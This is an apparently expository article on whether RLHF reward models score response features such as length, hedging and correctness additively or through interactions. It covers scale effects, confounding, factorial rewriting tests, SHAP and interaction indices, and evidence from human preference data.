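# Do reward models score response features additively or through interactions?

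## What a reward model is, and what it means for its score to be additive

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a chatbot's response and returns a single number predicting how much people will like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots to produce responses that score high. The reward model has to combine many properties of a response into one score, including its length, whether it hedges, whether it uses headings and bullet points, whether it agrees with the user, and whether it is right.

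The simplest way for a reward model to score a response would be to add some points for length and some for correctness, then subtract a point for hedging. Hedging would then lower the score by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. Alternatively, the effect of one property could depend on another, so that hedging lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of an incorrect one. Only experiments can show which way real reward models work, but the experiments are easy to misread without exact definitions, and "additive" is more ambiguous than it looks.

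### From comparisons to one number

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that ChatGPT made famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to predict these picks. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process, the stage that handles style and preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

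*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a comparison in which a user asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology and promises a new deadline, while the rejected one amounts to "say you were busy". The verdict is a single bit, so it doesn't record whether politeness, detail or length decided it. Training has to infer that from many such verdicts.

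To turn verdicts into scores, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

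Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows from assuming a noisy judge, who perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the logistic expression above.

The score comes from a modified language model. Developers usually take the network's internal state at the last token of the response, a long list of numbers, and attach a small layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. This last step is always a sum, but the numbers it adds come from many layers of non-linear computation over the whole text and are not themselves features such as length, hedging or correctness. The effect of a hedge on those numbers can depend on anything else in the response, so the architecture doesn't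 determine whether the score is additive in such features.

### A sum, and a score that breaks it

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number capturing some interpretable surface attribute. Word count is a feature, and so is whether the response contains a bulleted list (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). We can treat correctness the same way, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, though it is hardly a surface attribute.

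A score is additive in a set of features if it has the form

r(prompt, response) = b(prompt) + f₁(length) + f₂(hedging) + f₃(correctness) + …

where b is a baseline that depends on the prompt alone and each f depends on one feature only. Statisticians were predicting Bradley-Terry scores from features long before language models. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts, Springall in 1973 took a competitor's ability to be a linear combination of features, the plainest sum there is, and De Soete and Winsberg in 1993 used splines, which are flexible curves. A neural reward model makes no such assumption. Its score may still turn out to be close to a sum, but nothing in the training objective requires it.

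Suppose we have four answers to one factual question. A reward model gives the first, which is correct and direct, a score of 4. The second is the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of it, and it scores 3. The third is wrong and direct, and it scores 1.

| | Direct | Hedged | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 if the score is a sum; 2 in this example | −1 if a sum; +1 here |

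Hedging lowers the score by one point and being wrong lowers it by three, so an additive model predicts 4 − 1 − 3 = 0 for an answer that is both wrong and hedged. Suppose the reward model gives it 2. The interaction between hedging and correctness is the amount by which the effect of hedging changes when the answer goes from correct to wrong, which here is (2 − 1) − (3 − 4) = 2. The effect of being wrong also changes by 2, from −3 on a direct answer to −1 on a hedged one. Medical statisticians use this quantity when they test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* writes it as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, the result with both treatments, minus the result with each alone, plus the result with neither.

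The main effect of a feature is its effect averaged over the values of the others. For correctness that is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. For hedging it is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, even though hedging changes the score by one point on every answer in the table. Anyone who reports only main effects will wrongly conclude that hedging doesn't affect this model's score. The average also depends on the mix of answers, which it wouldn't if the score were additive. If nine in ten answers are correct, the average effect of hedging is −0.8; if nine in ten are wrong, it is +0.8.

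A reward model needs an interaction to treat hedging sensibly, so an interaction is not in itself a defect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a reward model that is capable at a task should rank the four answers: correct and direct first, then correct and hedged, then wrong and hedged, then wrong and confident. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 produce this ranking. An additive score can't produce it without ties, because it applies the same penalty or bonus for hedging whether the answer is right or wrong.

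Any score can be made additive simply by changing the list of features. If "wrong and hedged" counts as a feature in its own right, worth two points, the table becomes a sum of three terms. Whether a score is additive therefore depends on the list, and calling it additive is informative only if the list consists of properties that people would have named anyway.

### The answer depends on the scale

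Take a second reward model, and two features worth one point each. Responses with neither score 0, responses with one of them score 1, and responses with both score 2. That is a perfect sum. Many studies report win rates rather than scores, however, so let these responses compete against a fixed opponent:

| Opponent's score | Win rate with neither | With either one | With both | Interaction in win rates |
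|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | +0.08 |

Against the weakest opponent, adding the separate gains predicts a win rate of 0.96 for the response with both features, but the actual rate is 0.88, so the features seem to interfere with each other. Against the strongest opponent, they seem to reinforce each other. The responses have the same scores against every opponent, and only their position on the S-shaped logistic curve changes.

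Psychologists have known about this mistake for decades and, by their own account, still make it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisit a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus and borrow an example from him. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal when measured in km/h but not in minutes. Loftus called this sort of interaction removable because it disappears if the scale is stretched in some way that keeps the values in the same order.

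An order-preserving change of units cannot remove an interaction that crosses over, because it cannot turn a rise into a fall. In the table of four answers, for example, hedging lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of a wrong one. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another. A crossover is therefore the safest evidence against additivity, whereas evidence from weaker interactions depends on which scale we trust.

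For reward models, the score is a better scale than the win probability for judging additivity. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives r(A) − r(B) = log(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so a change in A's score changes the log-odds by the same amount against any opponent. In the second example, the odds against an opponent with a score of 0 are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39. The effects on the odds multiply exactly when the effects on the score add. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, warns that the absence of an interaction in log-odds does not guarantee its absence in probabilities.

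A second reason is that the usual training algorithms use the score itself, not just the ranking it implies. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

This scale is a natural choice, but not the only one. It is natural if the judge's errors follow a Gumbel distribution. If they were normally distributed, the natural scale would be slightly different, and a score that is a perfect sum on the first scale would not be quite additive on the second. Some developers squash scores into a bounded range before training on them, in which case the squashed score is the one to test. If a developer just samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, only the order of the scores matters, so a removable interaction doesn't affect which response is picked.

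### Only differences within a prompt count

The comparisons don't fully determine the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the win probabilities don't change either. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. If a poem scores 7 and a proof written for another prompt scores 4, those scores don't show which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

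The constant for each prompt doesn't affect interactions. An interaction is a difference between two differences in score, and a prompt's constant cancels within each difference, even when the two differences come from different prompts. It is therefore meaningless to ask whether cooking questions score higher than tax questions, but we can still measure whether hedging lowers the score more on tax questions than on cooking questions.

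Gaps in the data are a harder limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores support meaningful comparisons only between items, or features, that are connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators rarely compared answers that were both wrong and hedged with the other three kinds, the network extrapolated the score in the fourth cell of the table. The interaction is still real in the sense that it will affect training, but it may be weak evidence of what people want.

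The question about tax and cooking is an example of an interaction between a feature and the prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of human ratings, found evidence of such interactions in people's own judgements. Length had the strongest association with ratings, and an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings went with 1.93 more, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. But these weights varied with the request, in ways that participants shared. The 5.56 points are therefore a main effect, an average over requests, and the value of extra length on any one request may be well above or below that average.

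A reward model's score can be exactly additive on each prompt separately without being additive across prompts. For example, a bulleted list might raise the score by a point in a recipe and lower it by a point in a letter of condolence. The notation of Zeng and colleagues' linear formula obscures this possibility, because its features may depend on the prompt as well as the response. "Additive" therefore needs a qualifier, either "for a given prompt" or "with the same terms for all prompts", which is a much stronger claim.

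### Curves, confounding and shifting pressure

Three other things look like interactions and are not.

One is curvature, where a feature's effect varies with its own value. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons, then fitted a small network to predict the score from length alone. The score rose almost in a straight line with length for short responses, rose more slowly for medium ones, and varied erratically for long ones. Extra words therefore add less to the score of a longer response than to that of a short one. An additive score allows this because f₁(length) can have any shape.

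When features are correlated, a curved effect of one feature can look like an interaction between them. Suppose the score depends only on length, rising by one point per 100 words up to 200 words and by half a point per 100 after that. Suppose direct answers run to about 100 words and hedged ones to about 300. Another 100 words then adds a full point to a direct answer but half a point to a hedged one. An analyst who fits straight lines will report an interaction between length and hedging, even though hedging has no effect on the score. One precaution is to fit curves first and look for interactions only in what remains. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does this for human preferences, fitting a linear formula, then a curve for each feature, then a model that allows pairs of features to interact.

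Confounding is a property of the data. The polite reply to the professor was also longer, and such overlaps can be large. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models pick up harmful tendencies, includes a control set of pairs in which the more polite response is 29% longer and contains 37% more hedging words. The more polite response has an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the other response never has one. We cannot tell from these pairs alone whether a reward model trained on them learned politeness, length, hedging or punctuation.

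Because of confounding, a reward model may learn to reward length when annotators cared about courtesy, or an analyst may attribute an effect of length to courtesy. Both errors can be large even if the score is perfectly additive. A score can also contain many interactions when every feature varies independently in the data.

Training pressure can also shift from one feature to another. Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, and the policy gave shorter responses but became overconfident and less accurate. An additive score is enough to produce this result, without any interaction between length and confidence, because training can still increase the reward from other features when the reward for one is removed.

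### What an audit of one feature at a time can miss

People who check reward models for bias usually change one feature at a time. For example, they lengthen a response and measure the change in score, then add a hedge to the original response and measure again. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed the same practice among scientists who build mathematical models and called it perfunctory unless someone has proved the model linear. They argue geometrically that changing ten inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible inputs unexplored. Requiring linearity is slightly too strict, because if a score is additive but curved, sweeping each feature through its whole range in turn still recovers every term.

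With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 kinds of response to a prompt. The usual audit scores 11 of them, a baseline and ten responses that each change one feature. If the score is additive for that prompt, the other 1,013 scores can be calculated from those 11. Otherwise the calculated scores are guesses, because the audit doesn't measure how features interact. Interactions between pairs of features alone add 45 unknown quantities.

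The same thing happens on a small scale with the four answers. An auditor who starts from the correct, direct answer and changes one feature at a time measures 4, 3 and 1, and reports that hedging lowers the score by a point. A policy that often gets the answer wrong would gain a point by hedging, and training on this score would push it to hedge. Most people would welcome that result. But the auditor never measures the hedged wrong answer, so its score could be anything, even the highest of the four, without changing the report.

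## How to test whether a score is additive

For a given prompt, we can write any score that depends on a list of features x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on as a sum of increasingly complicated terms:

r = r₀ + Σ rᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + higher terms

The constant r₀ is the average score. Each rᵢ depends on one feature, each rᵢⱼ on two features jointly, and the higher terms on three or more. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. The score is additive if all the terms after the one-feature terms are zero, so researchers test additivity by estimating how large those later terms are. They can do this by fitting formulas to existing responses, or by writing new responses that differ only in the features of interest.

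Either way, they need a convention for what counts as a one-feature term. The four answers from the previous section score 4 (correct and direct), 3 (correct and hedged), 1 (wrong and direct) and 2 (wrong and hedged). If c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 for a hedged answer and −1 for a direct one, then the score is r = 2.5 + c − 0.5ch, with no term for hedging alone. If we instead code "hedged" and "wrong" as 0 or 1, the same scores become 4 − hedged − 3 × wrong + 2 × hedged × wrong, and hedging alone now seems to lower the score by one point.

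Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that this is a general problem. Analysts can move amounts between the one-feature and two-feature terms without changing any prediction, and they found models of real datasets whose terms gave contradictory impressions before and after such a move. They solve this by assigning as much as possible to the simpler terms, so that an interaction term contains only what no one-feature term can explain. The formula with c and h meets this condition if the four kinds of answer are equally common. A different mix changes the terms, so an estimate of the interaction term is incomplete without the data it came from.

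### Fitting formulas to existing responses

The first method takes a collection of scored responses, measures the listed features of each, and fits a series of surrogates, which are simple formulas that predict the score from the features. Each surrogate is less constrained than the one before. Several use decision trees, which sort responses into groups by yes-or-no questions about their features and assign each group a number. A tree of depth two uses at most two questions per response, so a sum of such trees can include interactions between pairs of features but not among three or more.

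| Surrogate | What it can represent | What a gain over the row above indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | A fixed number of points per unit of each feature | |
| One curve per feature | Any additive score | Curvature |
| Sum of trees of depth two | Curves and interactions between pairs | Interactions between pairs |
| Sum of deeper trees | Interactions among three or more features | Higher interactions |
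| Language model reading the text | Anything in the text | Properties missing from the list |

The gain has to be in accuracy on responses that were not used to fit the surrogate, because a more flexible formula always fits its own training data at least as well. When splitting responses into training and test sets, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, which predicts human preferences, keeps all the answers to one question in the same set. Otherwise a flexible surrogate could base its predictions on which question was being answered.

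Skipping a step makes a gain hard to interpret. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that sentiment and politeness markers have almost no correlation with which response people chose (0.017 and −0.007), yet adding such features to a text-based model improved its predictions. The paper attributes the improvement to interactions between features. That may be right, but we would also expect a near-zero correlation if a feature's effect were curved, for example if people liked moderate politeness and disliked both extremes.

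Accuracy at picking the winner of a pair can also miss interactions. Suppose the wrong, hedged answer scored 0.5 instead of 2. The interaction would be half a point, but an additive formula could still rank all four answers correctly, so freer surrogates would be no more accurate. With a reward model, researchers can avoid this problem by predicting the scores directly. With human choices, they have only the winners, and they must apply the formula to each response separately before taking the difference. Fitting a curve to the difference in length instead would assume that the same difference has the same effect whether the two responses are short or long.

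A surrogate from the first three rows may also approximate the score poorly. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study overall ratings that never fall when the mark on any single criterion rises. They prove that for some such ratings, linear formulas, sums of curves, and sums of curves with added interactions all have errors as large as those of random guessing, up to a constant factor. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often real evaluators resemble that case. Their alternative uses no fixed formula and assumes only that a higher mark never lowers the rating. Hedging violates that assumption if it raises the scores of wrong answers and lowers the scores of right ones.

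### How the data can hide or imitate an interaction

Confounding hides interactions by making some combinations of features rare. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, the best additive formula explains 80% of the variance in their scores and the interaction explains the other 20%. But if the chatbot that wrote the answers usually hedges when it is wrong and rarely when it is right, 45% of answers might be correct and direct, 45% wrong and hedged, and 5% each of the other two kinds. The interaction's share then falls to 8%. If the two rare kinds make up 1% each, it falls to 2%.

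The reward model and its two-point interaction are the same in all three cases. An analyst with the third dataset would find that adding pairwise interactions barely improves the fit, and might conclude that the score is practically additive. That would be accurate for these responses but a poor guide to training, because training can change how often each combination of features occurs.

When features are correlated, the one-feature terms also overlap. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that the terms are then no longer all orthogonal, so their separate variances need not add up to the variance of the score. We can still measure how much variance the best additive formula explains, but we need a further convention to divide that amount between features such as length and hedging.

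Confounding can also look like an interaction. If answers that are both wrong and hedged tend to be unusually polite, and politeness isn't on the list of features, points for politeness will look like a bonus for the combination.

Badly measured features cause similar trouble. Word counts are exact, but researchers often ask a language model to judge features such as whether a response is vague or well argued. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* had several language models score the same texts on the same criteria. On a set of mathematics answers, the median correlation between the main judge's scores on a criterion and another judge's ranged from 0.16 to 0.45, depending on the other judge. Predictions from all the criteria together were nearly as good whichever judge was used, so accurate predictions don't mean that each feature is well measured.

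Random errors in feature labels shrink interactions more than main effects. Suppose two independent features are each present in half the responses, and one in ten of each feature's labels is wrong. A main effect will then appear at 80% of its true size and the interaction at 64%, because errors in both features' labels shrink the interaction.

Labelling errors can make an additive score look interactive if the error rate for one feature depends on another. Suppose a reward model gives three points for correctness whether or not the answer is hedged, and half the answers in the dataset are correct. If the labeller misjudges correctness in 5% of direct answers but in 25% of hedged ones, which are harder to judge, correctness will seem to be worth 2.7 points in direct answers and 1.5 in hedged ones, an apparent interaction of 1.2 points that comes entirely from the labelling errors.

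*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* rescores each criterion on copies of the texts with the words shuffled. If "well argued" still separates good texts from bad ones, its score reflects length or vocabulary rather than argument. The paper also recomputes each criterion's predictive power among texts that match on a suspect feature. However, it acknowledges that we can't determine statistically whether length is a legitimate part of quality.

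### Rewriting responses to fill the table

The other method creates the missing combinations. In a factorial test, a researcher takes one response, writes a version for every combination of the chosen features, and scores all the versions on the same prompt. Two yes-or-no features need four versions, which fill a 2×2 table like the one for hedging and correctness. Every cell has the same number of responses, so the features can't be correlated.

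The weakness is the rewriting, which a language model usually does. When asked to change only the sentiment of a review, the model may also correct the spelling, tidy the formatting or cut a sentence, and the change in score then includes the effects of all these edits. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting twice. If the original response has the feature, the model removes it, then adds it back to the result. The researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both should have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction should cancel.

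They tested this on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, so that the two properties were correlated, and used GPT-4o for the rewriting. One such review scored −7.6 on a public reward model. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the bias of the single-rewrite estimate grew as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

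The correction also changes estimates for real features. When Reber and colleagues compared leading reward models, subtracting the average score of short responses from that of long ones gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that some of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it.

Their proof that double rewriting works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter must be no more likely to fix typos when it adds a feature than when it removes it. The second assumption is that the accidental changes add to the score without interacting with the target feature or with anything that the rewriter leaves alone. The method therefore relies on a limited form of additivity, but it can still test for additivity because the target feature may still interact freely with the unchanged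 properties of the response. If only the second assumption fails, the comparison still measures the feature's effect in the rewriter's text, which could differ from its effect in a chatbot's own prose.

The same procedure also provides a rough test for interactions. Reber and colleagues define separate averages for responses that originally had the feature and for those that lacked it, and warn that the two can differ substantially. If the score were fully additive, adding the feature would change the score of any response by the same amount, and the two averages would agree. A gap suggests that the feature interacts with another feature, but doesn't identify which one. The gap could also arise because the rewriter makes a stronger change in one direction.

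*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test how reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but changed only one feature at a time. It also reported how often the altered response won but not the difference in score, which is needed to compute an interaction. To extend the procedure to two features, a researcher could have the rewriter produce all four versions from an already rewritten response, including the version whose features match the original, so that none contains untouched text. A separate section covers factorial tests of hedging, flattery and other features.

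### Why interactions need more data

Even a perfect factorial test measures interactions less precisely than main effects. Suppose N responses are split equally among the four cells of a 2×2 table, and scores within a cell vary independently with standard deviation σ. Each cell average then has variance σ²/(N/4) = 4σ²/N.

The main effect of hedging is the average of the two hedged cells minus the average of the two direct cells. Each cell average has a weight of one half, so the variance is 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N, and the standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction adds two cell averages and subtracts the other two, each with a weight of one. Its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect.

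An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, and halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many responses as detecting a main effect of the same size. With σ at one point, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point main effect at the 5% significance level takes about 125 responses. A half-point interaction takes about 500, and a quarter-point interaction about 2,000. Some textbooks define the interaction as half of this quantity, which makes its standard error equal to the main effect's but also halves the effect, so the number of responses needed stays the same.

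These figures make it risky to read "not significant" as "additive". *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses the preferences of people and of language-model judges with ten regression models, and finds a significant interaction in only one. Even if no interactions existed, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. The other nine results don't establish additivity either, unless the data could have revealed an interaction large enough to matter. A confidence interval for the interaction is more useful than a significance test alone, because it shows which sizes the data have ruled out.

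Unlike people, reward models normally give the same response the same score each time, so most of the variation comes from differences between prompts and between original responses. If all four versions come from one original, those differences cancel, leaving only the uneven quality of the rewriting and real variation in the effects. This reduces σ, but the two-to-one ratio remains as long as the rewriting errors in the four cells are independent and similar in size.

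A complete test requires scoring every combination of features, which becomes impractical as features are added, since ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) scores a balanced selection instead. For every combination in the selection, it also includes the one with every feature switched to its other value. Switching every feature reverses the sign of the main effects but not of interactions between pairs, so adding the two scores cancels the main effects exactly.

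For ten features, the smallest such design has 32 combinations. It can't estimate every interaction separately, because the 45 pairs of features share 15 independent comparisons, about three pairs to each. A strong interaction in one pair will show up in the estimates for the others that share its comparison. The method randomizes which pairs share a comparison, so the estimates are right on average, and larger designs reduce the error. Kim and colleagues tested the method on models of tabular data, where changing a feature means changing a number. For a reward model, every combination would need a rewritten response.

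### Why SHAP values cannot settle the question

SHAP is a common method for explaining a model's prediction. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each gets credit for the increase in earnings when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of joining. In SHAP, the members are features, and the earnings of a group of features are the model's expected output when only those features are known. The features' Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

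SHAP therefore presents every prediction as a sum, whether or not the model computes one. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives the example f = X1 + 2·X2·X3, where the features are independent and have mean zero. At (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 3. Revealing X1 always raises the expected output by 1. Revealing X2 adds nothing if X3 is still unknown, because the expected value of X3 is zero, but it adds 2 if X3 is already known. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so X2 gets an average credit of 1, and by symmetry so does X3.

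All three features get equal credit, as they would if the function were the sum X1 + X2 + X3. But setting X1 to zero lowers f by 1, while setting X2 to zero lowers it by 2. No one could tell from the credits alone which function produced them.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a linear function of independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, as most people would expect. But in a product of independent features with mean zero, every feature gets the same share whatever its value. If the product has two factors, 10 and 0.1, each gets half the credit.

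The distortion can be large in practice. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) used Shapley values to measure how much each role in a search agent, such as reasoning or decision-making, contributed to the agent's improvement from reinforcement learning. For one model, training the reasoning role alone raised accuracy by 0.1 points, but its Shapley value was 10.3. Of this, 5.7 points were its share of pairwise interactions, and 4.5 were its share of interactions among three or four roles. For another model, training the reasoning role alone raised accuracy by 18.8 points, and its Shapley value was 20.6. The Shapley values alone don't show that reasoning helped the first model almost entirely through interactions and the second mostly on its own.

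SHAP values from many answers can hint at an interaction. If a score is additive and its features are independent, hedging gets the same SHAP value in every hedged answer. If our four answers are equally common, hedging instead gets −0.25 when the answer is correct and +0.25 when it is wrong. This spread suggests an interaction, but it doesn't show which other feature is involved, and averaging removes it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) plots average SHAP values for the complexity and emotion of responses with a trend line that either an additive or a non-additive model could produce.

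### Shapley values for pairs

Game theorists and computer scientists have extended the Shapley value to give pairs of features their own credit. These extensions, called interaction indices, start from the interaction in the 2×2 table. The size of that interaction may depend on which other features are present, so the indices average it over different sets of those features. They differ in the weights they use and in how they treat interactions among three or more features.

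The credits from the oldest index, the Shapley interaction index, don't add up to the prediction. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) introduces an index whose credits do. When this index covers only single features and pairs, a single feature's credit is the change in the prediction when that feature is added first. A pair's credit is its interaction averaged over random orders of adding the features. In each order, the interaction is measured with only the features added before both members of the pair. For f = X1 + 2·X2·X3 at (1, 1, 1), the index gives 1 to X1, 0 to X2 and X3 individually, and 2 to the pair of X2 and X3. These credits add up to the prediction, 3, and the pair's nonzero credit shows that f is not additive.

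Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) object in *Faith-Shap* that the Shapley-Taylor index gives too much credit to the largest groups it allows. They instead find the formula with single-feature and pair terms that best matches the model's output over all subsets of features. The two indices agree on the function above because it has no interactions among more than two features.

An index limited to pairs cannot represent a three-way interaction exactly, and the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap approximate it differently. For example, a score might give three points when three features are all present and zero otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns one point to each pair and zero to single features, which implies a score of 1 for two features without the third. Faith-Shap assigns 1.5 points to each pair and −0.5 to each single feature, which implies a score of 0.5 for two features and −0.5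 for one. The true score is zero in all these cases, so both indices are wrong, but Faith-Shap's total squared error is half as large.

The *shapiq* package (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) computes 18 such quantities, but exact values for 16 features require 65,536 evaluations of the model. For more features, *ProxySPEX* (2025) and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fit trees to a sample of evaluations and calculate the interactions from the trees. These trees are surrogates, like those in the first method, but they are fitted to inputs that the researcher chose.

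Nobody appears to have published work applying Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap to a reward model. *SCAR* (2025) uses ordinary Shapley values in RLHF, but for a different purpose. It divides a response's score among pieces of its text, so that the policy receives a reward for each piece and not just one at the end. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does something similar with single tokens. Both aim to divide the score into a sum, so it isn't a problem for them that the division hides interactions.

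To apply an interaction index to hedging or flattery, a researcher would still need a way to remove the feature. Removing flattery means rewriting the response rather than just deleting a word, which raises all the difficulties described above. If the researcher can do this for two features, and nothing else varies, the indices are redundant because each reduces to the interaction in the 2×2 table.

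## How well additive formulas predict preferences and scores

Researchers have fitted formulas to people's choices, to reward models, and to language-model judges, which are chatbots prompted to pick the better of two responses. In the most thorough comparison of additive formulas with ones that allow interactions, which used people's choices, the interactions barely improved the predictions. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a reward model's scores. The evidence about people is relevant because reward models learn from people's choices, but a reward model can also learn interactions that people don't have or miss ones that they do.

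### Additive formulas and people's choices

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* uses judgements that people made for their own purposes, such as which answer earned a bounty (points a user offers for a good answer) on a question-and-answer site or which stories readers upvoted on Reddit. The paper describes each text by dozens of criteria. Programs check some, and a language model grades the rest. For example, the model grades whether every inference in a mathematics answer is justified and whether a story's rhythm still works when someone reads it aloud.

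An appendix reports the AUC of a series of surrogates for three of these judgements, measured on texts not used to fit them. AUC is the chance that a surrogate ranks a randomly chosen text that people preferred above a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| People's judgement | Texts | Criteria | Linear formula | One curve per criterion | Trees of depth two | Trees of depth six |
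|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on Math Stack Exchange | 23,972 | 59 | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Bounty on Stack Overflow | 23,498 | 85 | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Upvotes for Reddit stories | 6,600 | 60 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.639 |

Allowing pairs of criteria to interact raises AUC by 0.002, 0.002 and 0.001. (The paper's own list gives 0.001 for the first gain.) When the paper compares other ways of combining the criteria on the two bounty tasks, it attributes differences of 0.003 to 0.004 to random variation between training runs, so the gains in the table may also be random. A formula with explicit products of the twenty strongest criteria reached 0.707 and 0.761 on the bounty tasks, worse than the plain linear formula.

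These three tasks show no sign of the worst case that Kitch and Shah described, in which all such formulas fail badly. Methods that assume very little about the function's form, such as predicting a text's outcome from the 50 most similar texts, did worse than the linear formula on all three.

This is good evidence that people's choices are close to additive in these criteria, but it doesn't rule out weak interactions. The 60 criteria form 1,770 possible pairs, and 6,600 stories are too few to estimate many weak interactions. Deeper trees lost accuracy on the stories, which suggests that they were fitting noise. AUC, like accuracy at picking winners, is also unaffected by interactions too weak to change the order of the predictions.

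Measurement error could also have hidden some interactions, because it shrinks them more than main effects. The median correlation between graders of the mathematics answers was at most 0.45. If their errors are independent and equally large, only 45% of the variance in each grader's marks reflects something other than error. With independent, normally distributed criteria, a main effect then keeps 45% of the variance it would explain with error-free marks, while an interaction keeps 0.45², or about 20%.

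The criteria also leave out the interactions that matter most for reward models. The paper treats some surface features as spurious and tries to remove their influence, for example by comparing only texts of similar length, so it tells us little about whether length interacts with other features. Its automatic checks of mathematical correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted (AUC of at most 0.55), so they are too weak to show whether people penalize hedging more in correct answers than in wrong ones.

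### Why a model that reads the text does better

The same paper trains a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict people's judgements from the text itself. It beats the criteria by 0.024 on each of the two bounty tasks and by 0.127 on the stories. These margins are at least ten times the gains from pairwise interactions. The criteria achieve about 90% of the model's improvement over guessing on the bounties, but only 57% on the stories.

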